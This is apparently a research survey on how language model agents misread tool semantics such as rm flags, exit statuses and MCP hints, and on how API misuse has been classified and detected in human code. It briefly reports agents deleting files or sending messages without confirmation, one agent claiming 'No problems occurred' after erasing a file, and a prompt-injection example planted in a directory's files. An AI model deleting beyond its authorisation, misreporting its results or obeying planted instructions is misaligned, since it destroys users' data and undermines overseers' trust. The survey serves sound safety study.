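# Misunderstood tool semantics as a source of harmful actions by language model agents

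## What a tool's semantics are and how an agent can misread them

A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. The tools may search a disk, run commands, send mail or move money. Some of the harm agents do comes from misunderstanding these tools. An agent can pursue exactly the goal its user set and still destroy the user's files because it is wrong about what a command requires, what the command affects or what its output means.

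Human programmers make the same kind of error when they use an application programming interface (API) to call someone else's code. Software engineers have classified these API misuses and built programs that look for them. A programmer's mistake usually has no effect until someone runs the code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as running commands on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so an agent's mistaken command takes effect at once.

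### The agent loop

A model by itself only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness gives the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and the model answers with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format. The harness runs the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next call based on it. A session may repeat this cycle, called the agent loop, hundreds of times. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

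The harness can also block a call or ask the user to approve it first. Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a mode where a model-based classifier decides instead. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic was making this mode the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026.

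In a structured tool call, the model in effect fills in a form. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name, an optional prose description and an input schema that defines the parameters the tool expects. Software can use the schema to reject a call that puts text where a number belongs.

A free-form shell command has almost none of this structure. The shell is the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems, and the shell tool in Anthropic's *Bash tool* takes a single string named "command" (its only other parameter restarts the session). The string can hold one command, a chain of them, or a script that writes another script. The arguments inside the string are untyped too. In *Caruca*, Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025) point out that a command receives its arguments as an array of strings and parses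 them by its own rules, with no standard way to signal that an argument was invalid. Agents still depend on the shell because a harness's built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations.

An agent can make a well-formed call without understanding the tool. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 randomly drawn servers and found no fatal schema violations. But a schema of names and parameters doesn't describe what the call will do.

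### The parts of tool semantics

A tool's semantics are what the tool requires before a call, what it changes, and what its output and exit status mean. The exit status is the number by which a command reports success (zero) or failure (anything else). A tool's semantics can be separated into preconditions, arguments, effects, scope and failure reports, and the Unix command `rm`, which deletes files, illustrates each. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, specifies how `rm` behaves (Open Group, 2024). The most important `rm` flags are `-r`, for "recursive", and `-f`, for "force". The table assumes that permissions allow the deletion and that nobody declines a prompt.

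| Command | `path` is a file | `path` is a directory with files in it | Nothing exists at `path` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm path` | Deletes it; exit zero | Error message, deletes nothing; exit non-zero | Error message; exit non-zero |
| `rm -r path` | Deletes it; exit zero | Deletes the directory and all its contents; exit zero | Error message; exit non-zero |
| `rm -f path` | Deletes it; exit zero | Error message, deletes nothing; exit non-zero | No message; exit zero |
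| `rm -rf path` | Deletes it; exit zero | Deletes the directory and all its contents; exit zero | No message; exit zero |

Plain `rm` requires that something exist at the path and that it not be a directory. The `-f` flag removes the first precondition and `-r` removes the second, so an agent that types `-rf` out of habit gives up two checks that could have caught a wrong path. The command string doesn't show whether the preconditions hold, because that depends on the state of the disk.

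Arguments are easy to misjudge because the shell replaces variables, tildes and wildcards with other text before a command runs, a step known as expansion. In `rm -rf dist/*`, `rm` receives a list of names in place of the wildcard pattern, and the model did not write those names and may not have seen them. Flag names can also mislead. "Force" suggests that `-f` overrides every obstacle, but `rm -f` does not remove a directory without `-r`.

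Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort tools into four types by effect, meaning any change that a call makes to files, data or services. A pure tool only computes from its arguments, a read tool reads the state without changing it, a write tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a destructive tool makes a change that can't be undone. Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients have read it. Kovalenko and Redchych separately record whether a tool is idempotent, meaning that a second identical call leaves the same state as the first. For example, `rm` is destructive, but it is also idempotent as long as nothing recreates the file between calls.

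People sometimes rely on `rm` to prompt for confirmation before it deletes a file. Under POSIX, `rm` without flags prompts only when the file is write-protected and the input comes from a terminal. When a harness runs commands without a terminal, there is no prompt, even for write-protected files.

Scope is how far a tool's effect reaches. Kovalenko and Redchych express it as a "footprint", a pattern over the call's arguments. For example, the footprint of a tool that changes a calendar entry is the one entry whose identifier is in the call. Plain `rm` has a similarly narrow scope, but with `-r` it extends to everything below the directory, at any depth. An agent can also overestimate the scope of `rm -r`, which deletes a symbolic link (a pointer to another file or directory) but not what the link points to.

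The exit status of `rm` does not always show whether files were deleted. With `-f`, `rm` can return zero when there was nothing to delete, perhaps because the agent misspelled the path. It can also return zero when a user answers "no" to a prompt and the file stays. A non-zero status can follow a partial deletion. If an agent runs `rm a b c` and `b` does not exist, `rm` deletes `a`, prints an error for `b`, still deletes `c` and returns a non-zero status.

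Agents can also misread structured tools. An MCP tool that fails during execution returns a result with a yes-or-no error marker. As *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) observes, that marker doesn't show whether the agent should retry the call, correct an argument, wait, use another tool or ask a human. The server may add an explanation in prose, which the model then has to interpret.

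Sometimes a tool's response doesn't give the agent enough information to choose a safe next action. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) considers a payment or other write that succeeds on the server but whose reply is lost. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the write had never happened. Let O(h) be what the agent observes after a history of events h, and S(h) the set of next actions that are safe after it. The interface is ambiguous when O(h) = O(h′) for two different histories while S(h) and S(h′) have no action in common. Reasoning alone then can't guarantee a safe choice. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice, receives no acknowledgment and pays again.

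The remedy in such a case is to change the tool so that it either offers a way to look up what happened or makes a repeated call harmless. Wang tested interfaces that make repeated calls harmless with models from three families, holding the task, the server and the injected failure fixed, and duplicate effects fell by 56.9 percentage points. An agent can retry after a timeout without believing anything false about the tool, so not every duplicate payment is due to misreading.

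Tool authors can declare a little of this in advance. MCP has four optional hints, described in a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), that indicate whether a tool is read-only, destructive, idempotent or "open-world" (in contact with outside entities). A client should assume the worst about a tool without hints. Coverage is poor and hard to measure. Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools on reachable servers in the official registry in July 2026 and found that 74.0% had at least one hint. However, a single publisher accounted for 45% of all the tools counted, and the share falls to 52.8% without it. In the random sample of 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints.

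Even a full set of hints leaves out scope and partial failure, and a hint may be false. A server can declare that a tool that deletes files is read-only. An agent that trusts this hint misunderstands the tool even though it read the declaration correctly. The hints may also never reach the model. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the first models they trained received only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters.

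### Misuse and misreading

A usage constraint is a rule that a correct call must satisfy, such as that the destination of a move must exist. A misuse is a call or sequence of calls that violates a usage constraint, whatever the cause. A misreading is a false belief about the tool's semantics. Either can occur without the other. For example, an agent that wrongly expects `rm` to ask for confirmation may still delete only the file the user wanted gone.

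Suppose an agent runs `rm -rf results` and deletes the only copy of a laboratory's measurements. Four different failures could have led to this same command. The agent may have pursued the wrong goal, clearing space when the user had asked it to archive the directory. It may have understood the goal but ignored a standing instruction never to delete anything without asking. It may have followed a sentence planted in one of the directory's files that told agents to remove everything, an attack known as prompt injection. Or it may have believed that `rm -rf`, like the related command `rmdir`, refuses to delete a directory that still has files in it. Only the last of these is a misreading of the tool's semantics.

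Published taxonomies draw these distinctions slightly differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies harm by root cause rather than surface behaviour, and reserves "tool misuse" for errors that arise between a benign goal and the concrete call. Zhong and colleagues use "incorrect tool use" for cases in which the model understands the task but handles the tool wrongly, and they allow a single report to have several causes. Anthropic lists "honest mistakes" among its four reasons for dangerous actions, and gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one reserved for tests. That is strictly a false belief about the resource, not the tool, but the distinction is slight in practice because the scope of a deletion depends on both.

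Anyone with a record of the calls, the constraint and the state of the system can work out whether an agent misused a tool. Kovalenko and Redchych automate this check with a verifier that replays an agent's calls against each tool's declared effects, without human labels or a second model as judge. In one set of tests, it counted 94 cases in which a small model deleted something or sent a message before the user confirmed the action. The count is exact, but it does not show why the model did not wait.

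An agent's belief about a tool has to be inferred from what the agent did or wrote. The best evidence of a misreading is a sentence, written before the call, that wrongly predicts what the call will do. Remarks made after the call are weaker evidence. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. It may have misread the result, but an agent that never looked at the result could have written the same words. The call alone often doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the tool. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) has an example in which a user wants to request $30 and the agent proposes a call to `money_transfer`, which sends money away. The agent may have misunderstood which way the tool moves money, or it may have lost track of the request.

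A guard can block a harmful call without knowing whether the agent misread the tool. Anthropic's classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's calls but none of the agent's prose, because a persuasive rationalisation could lead it to a bad decision. Misuse is therefore the more useful concept for prevention, while misreading matters more for fixing the cause, since a clearer tool description will do little for an agent that was following a planted instruction.

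### Checking a command

A static checker looks for errors in code or commands without running them. The simplest kind compares the command string with a list of forbidden patterns. More elaborate ones use a specification, a machine-readable statement of a tool's preconditions and effects. Researchers have written specifications for some shell commands. Dynamic checking means running the program, often in an isolated environment called a sandbox, and watching what it does.

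The command `rm -rf "$TARGET"` deletes whatever path the variable `TARGET` holds, so a static checker that has only this string cannot determine which files the command will delete. A dynamic check can list the files, but it protects them only if it can also undo the deletion. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. Staging cannot undo an effect that has already left the machine, such as a leaked password.

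Running commands can also produce the specifications that static checkers need. The Caruca system of Lamprou and colleagues uses a language model to extract a command's syntax from its manual, runs the command in a sandbox under many combinations of flags and file states, and turns the recorded behaviour into a specification. For `rm`, it generated 8,749,056 combinations, which gives some idea of how much an agent could misunderstand about a single command.

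Precision, recall and the false-positive rate describe how well a checker works. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 commands, of which 20 are harmful misuses and 980 are harmless. It warns about 65 commands, and 16 of those warnings are correct.

- Precision is the share of warnings that are right: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds: 16 of 20, or 80%.
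- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that the checker flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.

Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, three out of four warnings are wrong, because harmless commands are so much more common than harmful ones. The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from the company's employees' work and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions. Those figures come from separate collections, so they aren't enough to calculate what share of its blocks are correct. If one command in 50 were dangerous, about 81% of blocks would be correct; if one in 1,000 were, about 17% would. The 52 actions were also cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, so they are weak evidence about misreadings in particular.

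How much the older work on programmers can help depends on which of its categories of misuse, such as those of the API-Misuse Classification (MUC), also fit agents' errors, and on which of those errors a check can catch before the command runs. Whether a check is useful depends partly on which categories fit. For example, a static checker that looks for missing precondition tests is useful only if agents, like programmers, leave such tests out.

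## How researchers have classified human misuse of APIs

In MUBench, a collection of API misuses taken mostly from bug reports about Java programs, the most common error is a missing precondition check. MUC is based on this collection.

### Collecting the misuses

*MUBench* (Amann, Nadi and colleagues, 2016) separates violations of an API's contract from mistakes in a program's own logic. Under this distinction, never closing a stream (a channel for reading or writing data) is a misuse, but querying the wrong database column is a logic mistake because the query itself is valid.

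The researchers reviewed bugs from four existing datasets by hand and searched open-source projects for fixes to code that uses Java's cryptography library, which developers often misuse. They also ran a survey, in which 16 responses named 17 different misuses. The resulting dataset has 89 misuses, 77 from real projects and 12 from the survey. Sixty-one of the 89 caused crashes.

Each entry describes the misuse and its fix. In one entry, from the JavaScript engine Mozilla Rhino, the code called `initFunction()` twice along one possible path, which caused an infinite loop. The developers removed the duplicate call. The entry is labeled "superfluous call".

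Two years later the dataset had 100 misuses. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (2018), Amann, Nguyen and colleagues put the original number at 90, with 73 from real projects and 17 from the survey, and added 10 examples they wrote themselves, based on studies of API directives. *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?* (Monperrus and colleagues, 2012) defines directives as statements in documentation that make developers aware of constraints and guidelines. Some directives can't be violated because they only grant permission, for example to pass an empty value. Only 73 of the 100 misuses are therefore errors from a project's history, and the other 27 are examples written for the dataset.

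### The MUC grid

To derive MUC, the first author labelled each of the 100 misuses by how it broke its usage constraint. All the authors then reviewed the labels several times, merging those that meant the same thing and grouping related ones. This is a variation on grounded theory, which builds categories from the data. Two dimensions were enough to describe every violation: the usage element, meaning the part of the code involved, and whether that element is missing or redundant.

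The table below gives the number of violations of each type and an example of each. In Java, "null" is a reference to no object, and an exception is an error signal that interrupts the program unless the code handles it.

| Usage element | Missing | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Method call | 30: adding elements to a window without calling `validate()`, so they do not appear | 13: calling `remove()` on a list while looping over it, which causes an exception |
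| Condition | 48: looking up a key in a map without ensuring that the map contains it | 6: testing an object for null only after calling a method on it |
| Iteration | 1: calling `wait()` outside a loop, although it can return before the awaited condition holds | 1: initialising an encryption object on every pass of a loop, when this must happen exactly once |
| Exception handling | 10: not handling the error that an unusable encryption key produces | 1: catching every error, including the signal that the user has cancelled the operation |

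The violation counts add up to 110 because one misuse can have several violations. Omissions make up 89 of the violations, or 81%. Of the 48 missing conditions, 25 are null checks and 21 are checks on a value or state. The other two concern locks between parallel threads and the context in which code must run.

"Redundant" is a misleading name for some of these errors, because the category includes elements that a constraint forbids as well as elements that are unnecessary. The call to `remove()` in the table is one of the forbidden elements. If a constraint forbids deleting a directory while another program is using it, an agent that does so has made a "redundant" call in MUC's terms, although the problem is the damage, not duplication.

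A second Java dataset has a similar distribution. In *Active Learning of Discriminative Subgraph Patterns for API Misuse Detection* (2022), Kang and Lo applied MUC to misuses from 16 projects and found that nearly all were missing calls or conditions and none involved redundant elements. In *API Misuses* (2025), a dissertation that reviews this literature, Nielebock reports that the dataset has 115 misuses, including 62 missing conditions and 51 missing calls. The similarity between the two datasets supports the idea that most API misuses in Java code are omissions, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of programming.

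### What the 2018 version lost

The 2016 scheme was less tidy, with categories for missing and superfluous calls, missing preconditions and two kinds of missing error handling, but also for wrong calls and ignored results. *The Misuse Classification*, a two-page description of that scheme, adds wrong preconditions, such as a check with inverted logic.

A wrong call is one where the programmer has the right intention but picks the wrong variant of a method. The standard example is calling Java's `mkdir()`, which creates a directory only if its parent already exists, instead of `mkdirs()`, which also creates missing parents. A researcher who can label calls only as "missing" or "redundant" has to record this as a redundant `mkdir()` and a missing `mkdirs()`. Those labels accurately describe the repair but omit that the programmer had the right intention and confused two similar methods. This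 omission matters for studying misreadings, because a sensible intention combined with the wrong variant is about as close as code alone comes to showing a false belief about a tool.

An ignored result is a return value that the code never uses. Java's `setScale()` sounds as if it changes a number, but it returns an adjusted copy and leaves the original alone, so the call has no effect if the programmer discards the result. An agent would make an equivalent mistake if it copied a directory, ignored the non-zero exit status and deleted the original. Two coders who agreed on what happened could reasonably put this mistake in different rows of the 2018 grid, one as a missing condition and the other as missing exception handling.

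The later version did add a place for errors in loops, redundant checks and exception handlers that catch too much. It also suits its purpose, since Amann and colleagues built it to compare static checkers. Most of the checkers they surveyed learn common patterns of calls and look for code that lacks part of a pattern, so "missing" is a natural category for them. IBM's older Orthogonal Defect Classification, which covers software defects in general, distinguishes "missing" from "incorrect", but MUC has no equivalent of "incorrect".

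Neither version has a general category for wrong arguments, though the 2016 scheme covers some of them indirectly, through missing checks on a value. This gap matters more for shell commands than for Java, because much of a shell command's meaning is in its flags and paths. For example, `mkdir` fails in both when the parent directory does not exist. The fix in Java is to call a different method, while in the shell it is to add the flag `-p`.

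### Classifying by the broken rule

In *FUM* ("Framework for API Usage constraint and Misuse classification"), Schlichtig, Sassalla and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature and found that researchers used "misuse" and related terms inconsistently. They defined an API misuse as a violation of an API usage constraint, and tried the framework on CogniCrypt, a checker for cryptographic code. The same definition appears in work on model-written code, including *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025).

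FUM sorts misuses by the constraint that the code broke. Nielebock describes it as an extension of Monperrus and colleagues' taxonomy of directives, with constraints on three parts of an API method and a further group for constraints that involve more than one part:

- **The return value:** what the program must call afterwards, and whether it must check the result for null.
- **The call itself:** the order of calls, the conditions that must guard a call, and calls that the API forbids, for example because they are outdated.
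- **The parameters:** their state, type, text format and numerical range, whether they may be null, and how they must relate to one another.
- **Several parts at once:** exception handling, the thread in which code runs, and constraints that reach beyond the API's methods, such as interactions with the operating system.

FUM has six categories for arguments, so it fits shell commands better than MUC does. The failed `mkdir` breaks a constraint on the state of a parameter, because the parent directory has to exist. Conflicting flags break a constraint on how parameters relate. However, a coder has to know the constraint to classify a misuse with FUM, but can often use MUC by looking at the patch.

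The definition also leaves open who may set a constraint. Suppose an agent runs `rm -rf` on a directory that it has permission to delete but that its user wanted to keep. The call satisfies everything that `rm` requires. It would not count as a misuse by the standard that Amann and colleagues used for MUBench, just as a query to the wrong database column would not. It would count only if the constraints included rules from outside the tool, such as a rule that an agent may delete only files it created. A classification of agents' errors based only on the tool's own contract would therefore miss some of the most destructive commands.

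### Replacement and outdated calls

In *Demystifying and Detecting Misuses of Deep Learning APIs*, Wei, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues (2024) studied Python programs that use the two main libraries for training neural networks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. They collected 18,794 bug-fixing commits (recorded changes to a project's code) from the 200 most popular projects that use these libraries. They kept only small changes that involved the library's methods, parameters or conditions, and removed duplicates, which left 4,224 commits. Three of the researchers examined these by hand and identified 891 misuses.

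The scheme has three usage elements and four types of violation. An element needs replacement when the programmer used the wrong one. For example, code that converts data to whole numbers with `int()` may have to call `bool()` instead, because the library expects true-or-false values. An element is outdated when the library has since renamed or moved it but kept almost the same meaning.

| Usage element | Missing | Redundant | Replacement | Outdated | Total |
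|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 113 | 138 | 130 | 74 | 455 |
| Parameter | 88 | 56 | 60 | 115 | 319 |
| Condition | 43 | 29 | 17 | 28 | 117 |
| Total | 244 | 223 | 207 | 217 | 891 |

Replacement and outdated elements, which have no categories of their own in MUC, together account for 424 of the 891 misuses (48%). Omissions make up 27%, compared with 81% of violations in MUBench, and conditions make up 13%, compared with 49%. Parameters, which MUC does not treat as an element, are involved in more than a third of the misuses.

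The difference is not only due to Python. Nielebock reports on an earlier extension of MUC that sorted the edits in 528,546 bug-fixing commits from GitHub, which Wei and colleagues describe as coming from general Java projects. The extension already included a "replaced" type, which was the largest, with 220,969 edits against 219,338 for missing elements and 64,913 for redundant ones. Nielebock could not reconcile these figures with the study's total, so small differences between them mean little. Still, when a scheme has a category for the wrong element, coders put a large share of cases into it in both Java and Python.

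API misuse may not be the programmer's mistake when the call is outdated. The programmer may have read the documentation correctly and written a valid call that the library's maintainers later made invalid. A language model that learned a tool's interface from old documentation may likewise have understood it correctly, but its call is already invalid when the model writes it.

Wei and colleagues also use the term "misuse" more loosely than Amann and colleagues do. Their example of an outdated parameter is a change from `inputs` to `self.inputs`, which corrects a variable in the program and is unrelated to the library. Under the contract test from 2016, this would be an ordinary logic error. Some of the gap between the two datasets must come from such labeling decisions, but the published counts do not show how much.

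### How many bugs are misuses

Amann (2018), in *A Systematic Approach to Benchmark and Improve Automated Static Detection*, estimates that API misuse causes 9.1% of all software bugs in real projects. The figure appears to come from the manual review used to build MUBench. In the review's three general bug datasets, Amann and colleagues identified 96 misuses among 1,041 candidates, or 9.2%.

The share differs a great deal between the datasets:

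| Dataset | Candidates reviewed | Misuses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 357 | 14 | 3.9% |
| BugClassify | 294 | 26 | 8.8% |
| iBugs | 390 | 56 | 14.4% |
| QACrashFix | 24 | 15 | 62.5% |

Much of this variation probably reflects how each dataset's creators chose their bugs. QACrashFix, which is not among the three general datasets, consists of crashes related to the Android API, so a high share of misuses is unsurprising. Defects4J contains only bugs that developers fixed in a single commit and that came with a failing test. Some iBugs entries were not bugs in source code. The 2016 paper gives a pooled share of 6.6% for the datasets other than iBugs, but the counts in its table work out at 8.1%. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of about a tenth.

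Other researchers got much higher numbers by counting different things. Nielebock cites one study in which about 17% of the bug-fixing commits in six open-source projects concerned API misuse, and another in which half of the source files changed in bug fixes needed at least one API-related change. The second figure is an upper limit at best, since a programmer may edit an API call while fixing something else. Amann's estimate is lower partly because a person judged whether each bug violated a contract.

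These percentages can't be used to estimate the chance that a given call is wrong, because bug datasets leave out correct calls. The 48 missing conditions in MUBench show that this error is common among reported misuses, but not how often programmers forget a condition.

### What coding bug reports can show

These collections are useful as catalogues of possible errors, since a single report is enough to show that programmers call `wait()` outside a loop or catch exceptions they should let through. The frequencies are much less reliable. Several cells of the MUC grid contain only one example, so one more report would double them. The first author alone reviewed all of the original misuses except 16 from the cryptography library. The count of 25 missing null checks also partly reflects Java's behavior, because calling a method on a null reference in Java causes an exception. In a shell, by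 contrast, an empty variable usually disappears from the command, which still runs.

The category assigned to a misuse can depend on the repair as well as on the error. Amann and colleagues drafted their first scheme from the changes needed to correct each misuse, but their survey showed that a misuse can often be corrected in more than one way. For instance, to ensure that a program closes a file, a developer can add a call to `close()` or use a Java construct that closes the file automatically. The same faulty code looks like a missing call if it is classified by the first fix, but like missing exception handling if it is classified by the second.

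A more serious limitation is that bug reports cover only problems that someone noticed and thought worth recording. Crashes are easy to notice, and they make up 69% of the original MUBench. Wei and colleagues, who started from commits rather than failure reports, found crashes in only 36% of their cases. Another 24% produced wrong output, and 32% ran slowly. An agent's deletion of the wrong directory is also easy to miss, since the command finishes normally and may return an exit status of zero.

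Bug reports also leave out the mistakes that programmers catch early. Of the 17 misuses that developers named in the MUBench survey, only three had appeared in the review of existing bugs. Amann and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that developers remove many misuses during testing, before the code reaches a shared repository. An agent that runs its commands directly on a user's files has no such testing stage, so it can do damage through errors that a programmer would find on the first trial run and that are therefore rare in bug datasets.

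Finally, the reports contain little about what the programmer believed. Wei and colleagues classify "root causes", but these are technical, such as running work on the wrong hardware device (337 misuses) or using data of the wrong type or shape (246). For example, a programmer may write code that takes the next item from a list without checking that one is left. The faulty code and the patch are the same whether the programmer believed that the call returns null at the end of the list, when it actually throws an exception, or knew about the exception and forgot the check.

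## Tests of static checkers on human API misuse

A static checker can flag a missing check only if it has the rule that the code breaks. Writing these rules by hand for thousands of APIs takes a lot of work, so most researchers have tried to extract them from existing code. When Amann and colleagues compared four such detectors in 2018, nearly nine in ten warnings from the most precise one were wrong. Later detectors do better, mainly because they also draw rules from documentation and library code, but they still miss most missing conditions and nearly all redundant calls.

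### Mining patterns from code

The standard example is Java's `Iterator`, an object that hands out the items of a collection one at a time. Its method `next()` returns the next item and throws an exception if none remains, while `hasNext()` returns true as long as there is one. Code should therefore make sure that `hasNext()` returns true before it calls `next()`. A pattern-mining detector can find a version of this rule without a specification, in four steps:

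1. It reads every method in a project and records which API calls the method makes on each object. A method that loops over a list yields the combination `hasNext()` and `next()`.
2. It counts how often each combination occurs. A combination that reaches a set threshold becomes a pattern. Jadet, a detector for Java, requires 20 occurrences, and GrouMiner requires six.
3. It looks for usages that contain only part of a pattern. A method that calls `next()` but never `hasNext()` lacks half of this one.
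4. It discards deviations that are themselves common and ranks the rest. Jadet reports a deviation only if it is at least ten times rarer than the pattern.

Detectors differ mainly in what they record in the first step. PR-Miner, an early detector for C, records only the set of function names. Jadet adds the order of calls, and GrouMiner builds a graph that also contains branches and loops.

DMMC, another Java detector, uses a score in place of a fixed count. For a usage x, let E(x) be the usages that make exactly the same calls (x included), and A(x) the usages that make the same calls plus one more. The "strangeness" of x is

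1 − |E(x)| / (|E(x)| + |A(x)|)

and in its original version DMMC reports x if the score is above 0.97. Suppose one method calls `next()` alone and 49 methods call both `hasNext()` and `next()`. The score is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98, so DMMC reports the odd one out. If three methods make the same mistake, the score drops to 1 − 3/52, or about 0.94, and DMMC reports none of them. A mistake that enough programmers make no longer looks like a mistake.

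The method has two built-in limits. First, it cannot find redundant elements, because a usage with an extra call still contains the whole pattern. Second, a pattern shows that two calls occur together but not why. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2020) point out in *API-Misuse Detection Driven by Fine-Grained API-Constraint Knowledge Graph* that the real constraint on `next()` is that the iterator must have an item left. A detector that has mined only the order of `hasNext()` and `next()` may also warn about a harmless method that calls `hasNext()` and then never calls `next()`.

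### What twelve detectors can find in principle

Amann and colleagues found twelve detectors by searching the literature until no new ones turned up. They worked out from the publications which MUC categories each could detect, and confirmed this with each detector's authors, except in two cases. "Partly" in the table means the detector finds the error only under special conditions. GrouMiner, for example, can detect that a condition is missing but can't identify which one.

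| Detector | Missing call | Missing null check | Missing value or state check | Missing exception handling | Missing iteration | Redundant call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Miner, Chronicler, Colibri/ML, DMMC | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Jadet, Tikanga | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| GrouMiner | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| RGJ07 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
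| Alattin | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| AX09 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| CAR-Miner | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| DroidAssist | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

All twelve checkers can find some missing calls. Only four can find missing null checks or missing checks on a value or state, although missing conditions are the most common violation in MUBench. None looks for missing locks between threads, code that runs in the wrong context, or redundant elements other than calls. Only DroidAssist can find redundant calls, because instead of matching patterns it estimates how likely a whole sequence of calls is, then tries adding, replacing or removing calls to find a more likely one. Its creators did not publish a test of this.

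The gap in the last column matters for agents because a deletion that some rule forbids is a redundant call in MUC's terms, and a typical detector would be unable to flag it.

### Three experiments

The detectors' original papers report precision from 5.4% to 90.4%, but for different projects and with different definitions of a bug. None of the papers measured recall. Amann and colleagues therefore ran Jadet, GrouMiner, DMMC and Tikanga on the same code. These were the only detectors they could run on ordinary Java projects, because the other Java detectors depended on a code-search service that Google had closed or worked only on Android's code format.

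The first experiment measured precision. Each detector mined patterns from a single project and searched it for violations, which is the usual set-up in this field. Two researchers independently reviewed each detector's top 20 warnings on each of five projects. They were lenient, for example accepting a warning about a missing call to `hasNext()` even though it did not state that the program must also check the call's result.

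The second experiment tested which misuses the detectors could find under ideal conditions. For each of 64 known misuses, the researchers gave the detector the faulty file and 50 copies of a corrected version, to ensure it had enough examples of correct use. The third experiment measured recall on real projects without this help, using 39 known misuses and 14 new ones that the detectors had found in the first experiment.

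| Detector | Precision | Recall with correct examples supplied | Recall on real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jadet | 10.3% (4 of 39) | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 5.7% (3 of 53) |
| GrouMiner | 0% (0 of 66) | 48.4% (31 of 64) | 0% (0 of 53) |
| DMMC | 9.9% (8 of 81) | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 20.8% (11 of 53) |
| Tikanga | 11.4% (5 of 44) | 20.3% (13 of 64) | 13.2% (7 of 53) |

Even the figures in the last column overstate the detectors' performance, because the detectors had already found 14 of the 53 misuses. Of the 39 misuses that came from bug reports, the four detectors together found two. Both were missing calls that DMMC ranked 309th and 613th in its lists of warnings, so developers would be unlikely to see them.

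GrouMiner's fall from 48.4% to zero suggests that a single project rarely contains enough correct examples of an API to learn from. But even with perfect examples, it missed about half of the misuses, although in theory it should have found 75% of them.

All 14 distinct misuses confirmed in the first experiment were missing checks before code took an item from a collection, much like the `hasNext()` example.

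The study has some weaknesses. Two of the researchers had helped create GrouMiner, and the reviewers knew which detector had produced each warning, though this can hardly explain GrouMiner's score of zero. The researchers also had to leave out nearly half of the project versions in MUBench because the old code no longer compiled.

### Why rare code is not wrong code

Of the 213 false warnings in the first experiment, 73 (34%) flagged code that was uncommon but correct. Java's map entries, for instance, have one method that returns the key and another that returns the value. Programmers usually call both, so DMMC and Jadet treated the pair as a rule and flagged code that needed only the key. Another 41 (19%) flagged an equally correct alternative to the usual code, such as checking that a list is not empty, instead of calling `hasNext()`, before taking its first item.

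Another 51 false warnings (24%) came from imprecise program analysis. In some, the supposedly missing call was in a helper method that the detector had not followed. Better engineering could remove many of these warnings, but the false warnings about unusual but correct code come from the basic assumption behind pattern mining.

The assumption also fails in the other direction, because common code can be wrong. Ren and colleagues give the example of Java programs that search a string for a character and pass the position straight to `substring()`, which cuts the string there. If the character does not occur, the search returns −1 and `substring()` throws an exception. Programmers make this mistake so often that a miner would treat it as normal. A miner trained on shell scripts might well also treat `rm -rf` as normal and flag an unusual but correct command that an agent wrote for a one-off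 task.

In the second experiment, the main cause of misses was instead that the detector's record of the code left out the detail that made the code wrong. This accounts for 22 of the 48 cases (46%) in which a detector missed a misuse it should have found, given its design. For example, Java's `Cipher` class encrypts or decrypts data depending on a constant passed to its `init()` method. None of the four detectors records the arguments of calls, so they cannot distinguish code that passes the wrong constant from correct code.

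A detector for shell scripts that recorded only the names of commands would treat `rm notes.txt` and `rm -rf ~` as the same usage.

In another 15 cases, the detector failed to match the faulty code to the right pattern. Jadet stores each pair of calls in order, so two calls made in the wrong order form a pair that matches nothing. Jadet then treats the code as unrelated to the pattern and reports no misuse.

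### Detectors for one kind of error

AX09, a detector for C, checks only error handling. C functions usually report failure through a return value, which the program has to check. AX09 separates a program's normal paths from those that end in an error-handling block. It mines each group for sequences of calls, such as the clean-up after a failure, and keeps those that hold in at least 80% of cases. It then checks every path against these sequences and discards error cases that cannot occur.

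Its developers tested it on three projects and reviewed every warning instead of only the top-ranked ones. They found that 90.4% of the 292 warnings were correct, by far the highest figure among the twelve detectors. CAR-Miner, which looks for faulty exception handling in C++ and Java, reached 60.1% in a similar review by its developers.

The narrow focus probably helps, because a programmer may have many good reasons to call one method without another but few to ignore a failure. The result is also relevant to agents because a C function's error code resembles a command's exit status much more than a Java exception does.

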